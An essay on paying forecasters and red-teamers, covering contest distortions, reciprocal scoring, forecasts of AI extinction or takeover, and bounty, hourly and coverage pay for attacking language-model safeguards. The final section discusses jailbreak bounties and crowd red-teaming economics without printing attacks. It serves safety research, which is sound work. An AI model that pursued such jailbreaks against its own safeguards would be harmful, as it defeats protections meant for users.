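Most forecasts on Metaculus earn only points, but some tournaments also offer prize pools, including one on AI progress that offered $50,000. A prize pool gives forecasters something to compete for, but it also means they are no longer just trying to be accurate.

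### What prizes for the best do to forecasts

Suppose ten forecasters compete for one prize, which goes to the closest forecast on a single question, and all of them believe the event is 60% likely. If they all say 60%, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one of them says 95% instead, their chance of winning rises to 60%, because they are closest whenever the event happens, even though their Brier score would be much worse on average.

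The other nine can work this out too. If they all move to 95%, the tenth can say 90% and win alone whenever the event doesn't happen, which is four times in ten. Whenever all ten give the same forecast, each can gain by changing theirs, so the funder gets forecasts that depend as much on what forecasters expect each other to say as on how likely they think the event is.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace the formal analysis of such competitions to a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler. In that model, two forecasters predict one event, and each earns a proper score plus a bonus for beating the other. They typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. The bonus can also be informal, such as a title or a place on a leaderboard.

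Competitors have done this deliberately in real contests. In 2017 Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests, held one on predicting the results of a college basketball tournament. The winner told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament in which a perfect forecaster, who knew the true probabilities, faced 30 rivals on five questions. By reporting honestly, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, barely better than the 10% or so expected from luck alone. Distorting the forecasts on two questions raised this to 17.3%. Beyond about ten questions, the gain from distorting any one forecast was much smaller. A funder offering prizes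 should therefore ask many questions. This also reduces the effect of luck, since it takes about 100 questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give every forecaster a strict reason to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their remedy is to choose the winner by lottery and give better forecasters better odds. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1,

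chance of winning = (1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

Because no one can influence the other forecasters' scores, each person has the best chance of winning if they maximise their own expected score, which they do by forecasting honestly. In the ten-person example, an honest forecast of 60% gives a 10% chance of winning. Forecasting 95% instead gives an 11.6% chance if the event happens and 4.6% if it doesn't, or 8.8% on average.

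The remedy rewards honest forecasts but gives better forecasters only a small advantage. In a field of ten, nobody can have more than a 20% chance of winning on a single question, however good they are. Someone who knows the outcome and faces nine rivals who all say 50% has a 12.5% chance. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but slowly. Even with 100 questions, the forecaster in the example who knows every outcome would win only about one contest in three, because at least one of the nine rivals usually wins more lotteries by luck.

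This version also assumes that learning about one question wouldn't change anyone's forecast on another. That assumption is false for AI questions, since news of a sudden AI advance in mathematics should change forecasts about programming too.

Funders who divide a pool in proportion to scores create a different distortion. Suppose a large field of forecasters all believe an event is 80% likely. If the event doesn't happen, everyone scores badly, so each point earns a larger share of the pool. A forecaster who reports 60% while the rest report 80% therefore earns about 6% more on average than by honestly reporting 80%. The effect fades when the pool covers many questions, and a funder can avoid it by paying a fixed price per point. The total cost then varies, but the funder can calculate the maximum in advance because the quadratic score is capped.

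Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of distorted forecasts is more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. Averages tend to be too cautious when forecasters share much of their information, and exaggeration partly corrects for this. But a funder can make the correction itself by using more advanced methods to combine honest forecasts.

Prizes also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know, because sharing helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen report that the organisers of the $50,000 tournament on AI progress began requiring at least three comments from each participant, but participants still knew that sharing insights reduced their expected winnings. One of the ten top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus said they commented less, especially in tournaments with money, because not sharing was better for them. Eight of the top ten commented on 16%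 or fewer of the questions they forecast.

Sempere and Lawsen also think that forecasters who share what they know will gradually fall behind those who don't, so the leaderboard will fill with people who keep quiet. A funder who recruits from the leaderboard will tend to recruit those people. The funder can counter this by paying for explanations separately, as LEAP does. It can collect them privately with the forecasts and publish them after the question closes, when they can no longer help a rival.

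### Early answers and skipped questions

A proper scoring rule can also fail because of when forecasters are paid. For example, if the question is whether a company will announce a merger before the end of the year, a "yes" could come next week, but a "no" can't come until the year ends. If the funder pays as soon as the answer is known, impatient forecasters give more weight to the early "yes" and report too high a probability.

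Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out the size of the effect under the quadratic rule. If p is the forecaster's true belief, e is the chance that the event happens early, and r is the extra weight they put on early pay, then

best report = (p + e × r) / (1 + e × r)

If p is 30% and e is 20%, a forecaster who values early money 10% more than late money would report 31%, and one who values it twice as much as late money would report 42%.

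Hoga and Lehmann then looked for the effect in forecasts by 202 Metaculus users. When these users forecast 25% on questions with a fixed answer date, such as elections, the events happened 23.2% of the time. When they forecast 25% on questions that could resolve early with a "yes", the events happened 17.1% of the time. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for differences in topics and compared the same person's forecasts on both types of question. Impatience is a plausible cause, but people who expect dramatic events to happen sooner than they do would produce the same pattern.

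Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster who openly described this incentive in a comment on whether the US government would sue a large technology company. The forecaster, who ranked in the top 1% of users on the forecasting site CSET-Foretell, wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" would probably take five years to resolve, by which time they wouldn't care.

A funder can remove the distortion caused by money by paying for all questions on the same date, regardless of when each one resolves. Metaculus already pays its prize money on a fixed schedule, so the distortion that Hoga and Lehmann found there must come from points, which users receive soon after a question resolves. A funder should therefore hold back the scores as well as the money until that date.

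Some scoring formulas create a similar problem even for patient forecasters. According to Sempere and Lawsen, in 2021 Good Judgment Open and related sites averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. A question that resolved early counted as if the forecaster had covered its full planned length. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". A forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks. Dividing the sum of the daily scores by the question's planned length instead of its actual length fixes this.

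Paying for the average score also encourages people to skip hard questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.04 will worsen it by forecasting anything between 20% and 80%, whatever the outcome, even if that forecast is the correct probability. Uncertain questions are often the ones the funder most wants answered. The funder can require forecasters to answer nearly all the questions, as the Social Science Prediction Platform does, or fill in a standard answer whenever someone skips a question.

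### Paying for improvement on a machine

AI systems now forecast cheaply, so a funder may want to pay people only for what they add to AI forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 AI models with people on 200 questions whose answers were not yet known. The best models did about as well as the public's median forecast and significantly worse than the median forecast of 39 superforecasters.

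The models have since improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that difficulty-adjusted Brier scores fell from 0.131 for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (February 2025). According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, professional forecasters were still clearly ahead of the AI entries in a Metaculus contest in the second quarter of 2025. Companies have released much stronger models since then. A funder writing a contract in late 2026 should assume that the gap has narrowed a lot and may have closed, and should test the best available model on its own kind of question.

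The test has to use questions about the future, because the answers to old ones may be in the model's training data. Having both the panel and the model answer short-term questions for three months would give a rough idea of the difference between them.

The funder can then pay each person for the difference between the machine's score and their own:

pay = fixed fee + scale × (machine's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score), added up over all questions

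Forecasters still maximize their expected pay by reporting what they believe, because they can't change the machine's score. A forecaster who copies the machine earns only the fixed fee. If the machine's forecast is m and the forecaster believes p, the forecaster expects to gain (p − m)² times the scale by reporting p. On a $1,000 scale, with the machine at 30% and the forecaster at 40%, the expected gain is $10. The forecaster gains $130 if the event happens and loses $70 if it doesn't.

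The funder should subtract losses from gains over the whole contract and take any remaining loss out of the fixed fee, which must be large enough to cover it. If the funder forgave the losses on single questions instead, the same forecaster could report 100%, gain $490 when the event happened and lose nothing when it didn't. This would be worth $196 on average, compared with $52 for an honest report under the same terms.

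Improvement pay involves a lot of luck when the machine is good. In the example, pay on one question typically varies by about $100 either way, ten times the average gain. A forecaster who is right to differ from the machine by ten points on every question has about an 85% chance of coming out ahead over 100 independent questions. One who is right to differ by five points needs nearly 400 questions for the same chance. Most of the pay should therefore stay fixed. On a $300 scale, the ten-point forecaster would earn $300 on average over 100 questions, a reasonable addition to a $3,000 fee.

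The contract should specify the model, its instructions and the hour it makes its forecasts. If people can submit a week after the model, the funder will pay them for having seen another week of news. When someone skips a question, the funder can fill in the model's forecast, so that skipping neither raises nor lowers their pay. Karger and colleagues do something similar when an AI model fails to answer, filling in the crowd's forecast where there is one and 50% elsewhere.

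A machine baseline is also harder to manipulate than the panel's own average. Sempere and Lawsen point out that anyone paid for beating other forecasters can open extra accounts and fill them with bad forecasts. The panel's average can also be too easy to beat when everyone makes the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Paying whichever group did better would still have rewarded forecasts that shared this error.

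The machine's forecast can be wrong in the same way as the people's, and then nobody earns much for improving on it. But a forecaster who predicted the progress would earn a lot, and finding such people is useful.

Forecasters may worry that their written reasons will improve the baseline model and so reduce their future pay. The funder can promise not to show the model those reasons until the contract ends, and should pay for them separately either way.

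## Paying for forecasts that cannot be checked in time

Paying forecasters for accuracy works poorly on some of the questions that matter most to funders of AI-safety work, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 or permanently take control from people. A $1,000 bonus due in January 2101 is worth about $27 now at 5% interest, and most of today's forecasters won't live to collect it.

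The outcome will also be weak evidence of who forecast well. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with the organisers. Both groups expected humanity to survive, so if people are still here in 2100, someone who now thinks the two groups equally likely to be right should move only to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters.

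Nobody can pay forecasters if humanity goes extinct, either. Under the quadratic rule on a $1,000 scale, if humanity survives, a forecaster who believes extinction is 10% likely gets $990 for saying so and $1,000 for saying 0%, so anyone who cares about the money should report 0%. An AI takeover might leave people alive, but a pessimist could hardly count on the funder still being able to pay.

When a forecast cannot be checked in time, funders can instead pay for something they can measure within days or a few years. Each of these methods fails when what it measures differs from the truth.

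### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Under reciprocal scoring, a funder divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't talk to each other, and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. The funder can work out the pay as soon as everyone has answered. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might produce honest forecasts because, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

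Forecasters who are paid for matching each other can all settle on an answer that took no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can guess zero without any work, find 100 million with a quick web search, or reach 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match, so if they all expect zero, none of them gains by doing the work alone. Karger and colleagues solve this by assuming that one forecaster always does the work, that the others know it, and that everyone who does the work reaches the same answer. The last assumption is hard to accept for AI risk, where experts and superforecasters spent months on the same questions and their forecasts still differed by a factor of about eight.

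In their formal model, a forecaster who expects the others to be wrong reports a weighted average of their own best estimate and the forecast they expect from everyone else. The weights depend on how much they care about the truth and how big the prize is. Suppose someone believes a risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. They will report 4%. If the funder doubles the prize, the forecaster will report about 3%. Karger and colleagues avoid this distortion by assuming that everyone's evidence is unbiased, so that nobody has a reason to expect the others to differ. In practice, a bigger prize may lead forecasters both to do more research and to conform more.

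Private information causes a similar problem, because a forecaster has no reason to use a fact the other team won't know. Large teams reduce the problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%, compared with 35% for a team of ten. But an expert who learned something under a confidentiality agreement with an AI company can be nearly sure that the other team won't find it, whatever its size.

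Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend in the other team. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams' membership secret and using more than two teams. To discourage laziness, they would have forecasters contribute visibly to team discussions and compete to write the best explanations.

### What the experiments tested

Karger and colleagues found reciprocal scoring about as good as a proper scoring rule in a randomised experiment, but the conditions were favourable. In early June 2021, the 1,284 participants answered ten questions about figures for the end of that month, such as the oil price and Covid cases in New York. The five best in each paid group won $100 each, and five people in the control group won the same amount by lottery.

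The median person was 0.18 standard deviations more accurate under reciprocal scoring than the median person in the control group, and 0.19 more accurate under the proper scoring rule. When Karger and colleagues scored people's whole range of estimates instead of just the middle one, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than the proper rule, a statistically significant difference.

People under reciprocal scoring had to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who were competing for accuracy prizes and so had a reason to get the facts right. On a question about 2100, the target group has no such prize to win, so the experiment doesn't show that reciprocal scoring would work for such questions.

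In a second study, closer to the intended use, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted in August 2020 how many Covid deaths the US would have with and without various policies, such as a mask mandate. Each forecaster earned more the closer their predictions were to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar (correlation 0.83).

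The forecasters' combined median also underestimated the death toll, at about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The country reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Later studies supported their view that bans on large gatherings did little, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

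In an anonymous survey after the study, Karger and colleagues asked the forecasters whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though on average their reports differed from their beliefs by only about 15%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring on much longer-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' forecasts and arguments.

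*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes two kinds of reward for the forecasts. On questions about 2024 and 2030, participants could win prizes for accuracy, payable after those dates. On some questions, the institute also rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say. Participants gave their own forecasts separately from these predictions, so they didn't have to distort their own view of 2100 to win a prize. However, no prize gave them a reason to make that view accurate.

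People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. Hadshar compares the whole group's median forecasts for 2100 with those of the fifth who were best at this.

| Risk from AI by 2100 | Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
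| Population falls below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Population falls below 5,000 | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

There are good reasons to doubt that the lower estimates are more trustworthy. The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters did better than the experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Their scores may therefore reflect how well they know each other.

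What a funder should do can depend on which forecasters it believes. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of extinction from engineered diseases 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. Under the experts' forecasts, speeding up science could do more harm than good if the long-run future is valuable enough, but the future would have to be worth vastly more to reach the same conclusion from the superforecasters' forecasts.

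### Does this reward conformity?

Paying people to match each other rewards conformity when they have reason to think the others are mistaken. Karger and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Waggoner and Chen showing that if two people earn more the closer their answers are, their answers settle on what is common knowledge between them. Those answers would omit a warning that only one of them has noticed, and a funder worried about AI may want that warning most.

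Groups paid for accuracy can also share a mistake, but they lose money once the outcome is known. The two Covid teams could have earned nearly the full prize for agreeing on a figure that was 100,000 deaths too low. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement between teams may come from shared misconceptions. They recommend using reciprocal scoring alongside questions with checkable answers, and asking forecasters to predict both the outcome and other people's forecasts on the same question. A funder could then see whether the people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well, at least over a year or two.

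Funders can reduce the pressure to conform by asking separate questions, as the tournament did. They can ask for each person's own forecast without attaching a prize to it, then pay people for accurately predicting the forecasts of a group that disagrees with them. A worried expert who correctly predicts that superforecasters will say 0.4% has shown that they understand the other side without having to change their own forecast. This helps funders find people who can explain a disagreement, but it doesn't show who is right.

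### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score answers against other people's answers instead of against the facts. Another member is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how the rest of the group will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

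score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average share predicted for it)

People also earn something for predicting the shares accurately. Prelec's version uses a geometric average, but an ordinary average is enough to show how the method works.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a funder asks 100 specialists whether a company's safety plan would catch a deceptive AI model. Specialists who believe the answer is yes expect 30% of the group to say yes, while those who believe it is no expect 15% to say yes. If 30% do say yes, the average prediction is 19.5%, so "yes" is surprisingly common. If 15% say yes, the average is 17.25%, so "no" is surprisingly common. Each specialist therefore expects to earn more by answering honestly.

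The score rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so the method cannot detect a mistake that most specialists sincerely make. It also assumes that people start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen since, which poorly describes the disagreement about AI risk. A group can also make an answer surprisingly common by agreeing to give it.

Karger and colleagues cite a large online study in which the method made people more honest. It is therefore most promising where people know something but may not want to say it, such as when a funder asks AI company staff whether their employer skips safety tests. It is much less useful for forecasting extinction by 2100, where most people are probably sincere and nobody knows the answer.

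### A question that only the panel can settle

Similarly, the organisers of the LEAP survey asked panelists to predict the panel's future opinion. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched actual progress. They wanted a question they could score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been.

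Their report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed a problem, and the blogger titotal worked out how large it could be. The chance of rapid progress, the share of panelists who will choose "rapid", and the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice are three different quantities.

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. LEAP's scoring penalised squared errors, so this panelist's best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" was 35%. If the scoring had penalised absolute errors, their best forecast would have been 20%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. One panelist, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question, and others probably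 did too.

The organisers corrected their report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, defended asking about the panel. He argued that if a panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, his prediction of his peers' answers is more useful than his own opinion, and the organisers can reward him for accuracy. Karger also said that the problem had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the other results.

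titotal's reply on the substance is persuasive, though. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. A funder can't tell these people apart with one question. titotal suggests first asking directly for the chance of rapid progress, which the organisers can't score, and then asking what the panel will say, which they can. The funder would use the direct answer as the forecast and attach any prize to the other one.

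### Paying on nearer questions

Funders can also pay for accuracy on questions that resolve soon and seem to bear on the distant one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would choose these questions by how much the answer would change forecasters' minds. If A is the nearer event, then

evidence ratio = difference between the average long-run forecasts with and without A ÷ average spread of forecasts within each case

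Suppose forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 12% on average if AI passes a demanding test by 2030, and at 4% if it doesn't. If their forecasts in each case have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the ratio of the gap between the averages to the standard deviation is 1.6. The ratio would be about zero if the forecasts were instead conditional on whether the Red Sox win baseball's World Series.

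The ratio depends on forecasters being right about what the nearer event would show. In the 2022 tournament, it was hard to find nearer questions that separated the two sides. Karger said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the third of participants most worried about AI and the least worried third gave similar median forecasts on short-run questions. Because the groups' forecasts for 2024 were so similar, the events of that year can't show which group is right about 2100, where they disagree.

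The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters had similar accuracy on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve, but differed more in their forecasts of AI progress. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Experts had given an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and superforecasters 2.3%.

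The experts did worse on some climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. The AI results are therefore not enough to conclude that the experts are also right about extinction.

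The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of long-run risks, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. This doesn't show whether they will be more accurate about the long run, since none of those questions has resolved. The next batch of questions, due in 2030, will test forecasts made eight years ahead, which is still far short of 2100.

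Individual participants also failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. Paying for accuracy on such questions rewards forecasters for expecting little change, which would be disastrous if an unprecedented event were coming. Paying for forecasts on questions that resolve sooner is worthwhile if the funder wants those answers for their own sake, but so far there is no evidence that it identifies the people to trust about 2100.

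### Paying for explanations that help others

A funder can pay for explanations that make other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose measuring an explanation's value as the average improvement in its readers' Brier scores:

value = average of (p − x)² − (p′ − x)²

Here p is a reader's forecast before reading the explanation, p′ is their forecast afterwards, and x is the outcome (1 or 0). On a $100 scale, a writer whose explanation moves a reader from 20% to 50% earns $39 if the event happens and loses $21 if it doesn't. If the writer thinks the true chance is 50%, they expect to earn $9 by moving the reader from 20% to 50%, but $0 by moving them from 20% to 80%, so the formula discourages exaggeration.

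But it still needs an outcome, so it can't directly reward an explanation about 2100. It also pays nothing for an argument that doesn't change readers' minds, however good it is, and little to the second person who makes the same point.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament's organisers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations, but few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. The format may have contributed too. In comments on the announcement, one participant said teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements properly.

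### When to pay a fixed fee and review the reasoning

A fixed fee is better when the funder mainly wants to understand a long-run risk, especially if there are few experts, some have confidential information, or they belong to opposing camps. Each of these conditions weakens reciprocal scoring. The tournament also suggests that distant prizes don't keep experts working. A commenter on the institute's announcement gave the drop-out rate as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. One participant who stayed mentioned the money for "just keeping at it", and another lost motivation because everything took longer than expected.

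The fee should cover the hours forecasters actually work, which Clancy puts at dozens per person in the tournament. At $100 an hour, 30 hours cost $3,000. The funder can also pay two reviewers for two hours each, which adds $400, or 13%. The reviewers should come from different sides of the dispute and read the reasoning with the final probability removed, so they can't simply reward a number they like. They might check whether the forecaster has broken the risk into steps, answered the best argument against their view and named something that would change their mind. If the work falls short, the forecaster revises it before getting the last part of the fee.

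A funder can read a forecaster's argument and judge it, while a reciprocal score only measures how close the forecaster came to other people's forecasts. Reviewers do have biases, though, and a well-written argument can be wrong.

Some of the paid time should go on asking the question in different ways. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of as a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower, according to another comment on the announcement. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but nobody had tested this when the organisers discussed it. An expert who gives 2% in one format and 1 in 50,000 in the other should spend some of those 30 hours finding out why.

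Reciprocal scoring is more useful when a funder has dozens of forecasters with good records, the relevant evidence is public, and a decision can't wait. Ranking ten proposed AI regulations by how much they would reduce accidents is a good example. Even then, the prize should be a small addition to a fixed fee, and the funder should publish each group's forecasts separately, because an average of 3% and 0.38% would hide the disagreement the funder paid to learn about.

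## Paying red-teamers for time and for finds

A funder can rerun a red-teamer's attack the same afternoon, so paying for finds doesn't involve the long waits that spoil prizes for distant forecasts. But most serious attempts on a strong safeguard fail. A careful attempt that fails is useful evidence that the safeguard works, yet a red-teamer paid only for finds earns nothing for it.

### By the hour and by the conversation

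*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to try to make chatbots say harmful things. The company recruited 307 of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn $15 an hour or more. The other 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Neither group's pay depended on whether an attack worked.

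Paying by the conversation encouraged people to rush. Some workers got through many conversations with little thought by reusing one question and changing a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay, since people on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing tasks faster. At $8.50 for a set of five conversations, someone who spends an hour on each set earns $8.50 an hour, while someone who finishes a set in ten minutes earns $51 an hour.

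An hourly rate removes that temptation, though it doesn't reward effort either. We can't tell from the exercise which kind of pay produced better attacks, because Anthropic didn't randomly assign people to each kind and only 17 people worked by the hour.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. They averaged more than 600 attacks each and earned about $1,000 apiece, while the others averaged fewer than 30 attacks. Some of this imbalance would occur under any scheme that lets people choose how much to work, but a funder who wants many different minds on a problem should limit the number of sets per person. The workers also differed a lot in how well they drew out harmful answers, and the busiest weren't necessarily the best. A sensible approach is to pay everyone for a small first batch, then offer the most skilled people more work by the hour.

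Pay for human red-teamers varies widely. In the review that Feffer and colleagues published in November 2026, it ranged from $38 for a session of under an hour to $2,000 for professionals working over hours or days. A professional who worked 24 hours for $2,000 would have earned about $83 an hour. Some exercises also rewarded performance. Of the 38 exercises that used people, the review lists 12 that paid money and two that used other incentives, so funders have few published rates to compare.

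### What a searcher earns on a bounty

The workers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise judged about 35% of their own attacks successful. If Anthropic had paid only for successes, someone who made 100 attempts would have expected 35 finds, give or take about five, and earned an income almost as steady as a wage. Pay for finds becomes unpredictable when success is rare, as it is against the best current safeguards.

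OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to defeat the safeguards on all five of its test questions. In July, OpenAI made it a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Red-teamers must apply with their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement.

Someone who needs 100 hours for a serious attempt and has a 2% chance of success earns $1,000 on average from a $50,000 bounty, or $10 an hour. The original $25,000 bounty was worth $5 an hour. Freelance red-teamers can get $40 to $65 an hour for routine work. The bounty would have to be $250,000 to average $50 an hour, and 49 in 50 such people would still get nothing.

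Paying only the first success lowers each red-teamer's chance of being paid. If 20 people each have a 2% chance of success, there is a 33% chance that at least one succeeds. The funder expects to pay about $8,300 from a $25,000 reward, or roughly $4 for each hour the 20 people work. The July announcement doesn't repeat the condition that only the first success counts.

Anthropic's bounties give a rough idea of the real odds. The company reported in early 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype safeguard for a reward of up to $15,000, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. If 100 hours of work gave a 2% chance of finding one, 3,000 hours would still end without a winner 55% of the time, but with a 10% chance that would happen only 4% of the time. Anthropic then ran a week-long public challenge, in which four of the 339 participants passed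 every level and shared $55,000, or about $15 for each of the estimated 3,700 hours spent on it.

Public contests spread money more widely, but most entrants still earn nothing. Gray Swan's contest with the UK's AI Security Institute paid 161 people from a field of thousands. Even with only 2,000 entrants, 92% would have gone unpaid. Scoring rules also affect which attacks people try. Feffer and colleagues found contests that gave more points for attacks that took fewer turns of conversation, and some gave none beyond a set number of turns. These rules simplify scoring but discourage the longer attacks that a determined criminal might try.

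A bounty is a very cheap way for a funder to buy search time. Paying twenty people $50 an hour for 100 hours each would cost $100,000. At the current reward, a bounty that pays only the first success would get the same hours for an expected $17,000 or so. But the funder doesn't choose who searches or what they look at. People with much better odds than 2% will try, but so will people who overrate their chances.

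An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret. The safeguard may be strong, the reward may have been too low, or participants may have given up early. A funder can at least offer participants a small payment to log their hours and the areas they tried.

### Coverage pay

Coverage pay is a fixed fee for searching an agreed area in an agreed way and writing up what was tried. The red-teamer gets the fee whether or not they find anything, but has to complete the search and the write-up, not just put in the time.

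The fee is worth paying only if the search is careful. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious flaw in some area. If a careful search would find such a flaw 60% of the time and it finds nothing, the funder should lower that chance to 29%. If a careless search would find the flaw only 10% of the time and it finds nothing, the funder should lower the chance only to 47%. The reports from the two searches might look much the same, since neither found a flaw.

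A developer can check whether red-teamers are searching properly by planting flaws. It can have them attack an older version of its safeguard that has, for example, eight weaknesses the developer has since found and fixed. Someone who finds six of the eight is clearly searching properly, and someone who finds one probably isn't. The red-teamers should know that there are planted flaws, but not where or how many. This is a much better check than reading the write-up, but past flaws may be easier to find than the ones that remain, so finding six of eight doesn't mean that a red-teamer would find 75% of the unknown flaws.

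A funder can also pay two people to search the same area separately and compare what they find. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are the same, the second person found half of the first person's flaws. If the second person found about half of all the flaws, their 10 imply a total of about 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. People who use the same AI tools will find many of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The funder should therefore choose people with different methods and treat the estimate as a minimum.

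The agreed area matters because people who choose their own topics leave gaps. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, nobody in the crowd tested whether the models would write harmful code, and Anthropic's staff found successful types of attack that the crowd had missed. A funder might divide the work into 40 areas, covering ten topics in each of four languages, and pay $400 for eight hours on each area, or $16,000 in total. Having a second person repeat ten of the areas would add $4,000.

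Coverage pay and a bounty work well together. In the earlier example, a $4,000 coverage fee would raise the searcher's average pay from $10 an hour to $50, and the chance of winning $50,000 would still give them a strong reason to find something. Hiring ten searchers on these terms would cost $40,000 in fees, plus about $9,000 in expected bounty payments if only the first success is paid. There is an 18% chance that at least one of them succeeds. If nobody does, the funder still has ten documented searches, whereas a bounty alone would leave only an unclaimed prize.

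| What the funder pays for | How a worker can earn more without searching better | What the funder has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Work slowly | Time logs |
| Conversations | Keep them short and repetitive | Variety and effort |
| Finds | Submit many small, doubtful or reworded ones | Validity, severity and duplicates |
| Coverage | Search each area superficially | Planted flaws or repeat searches |

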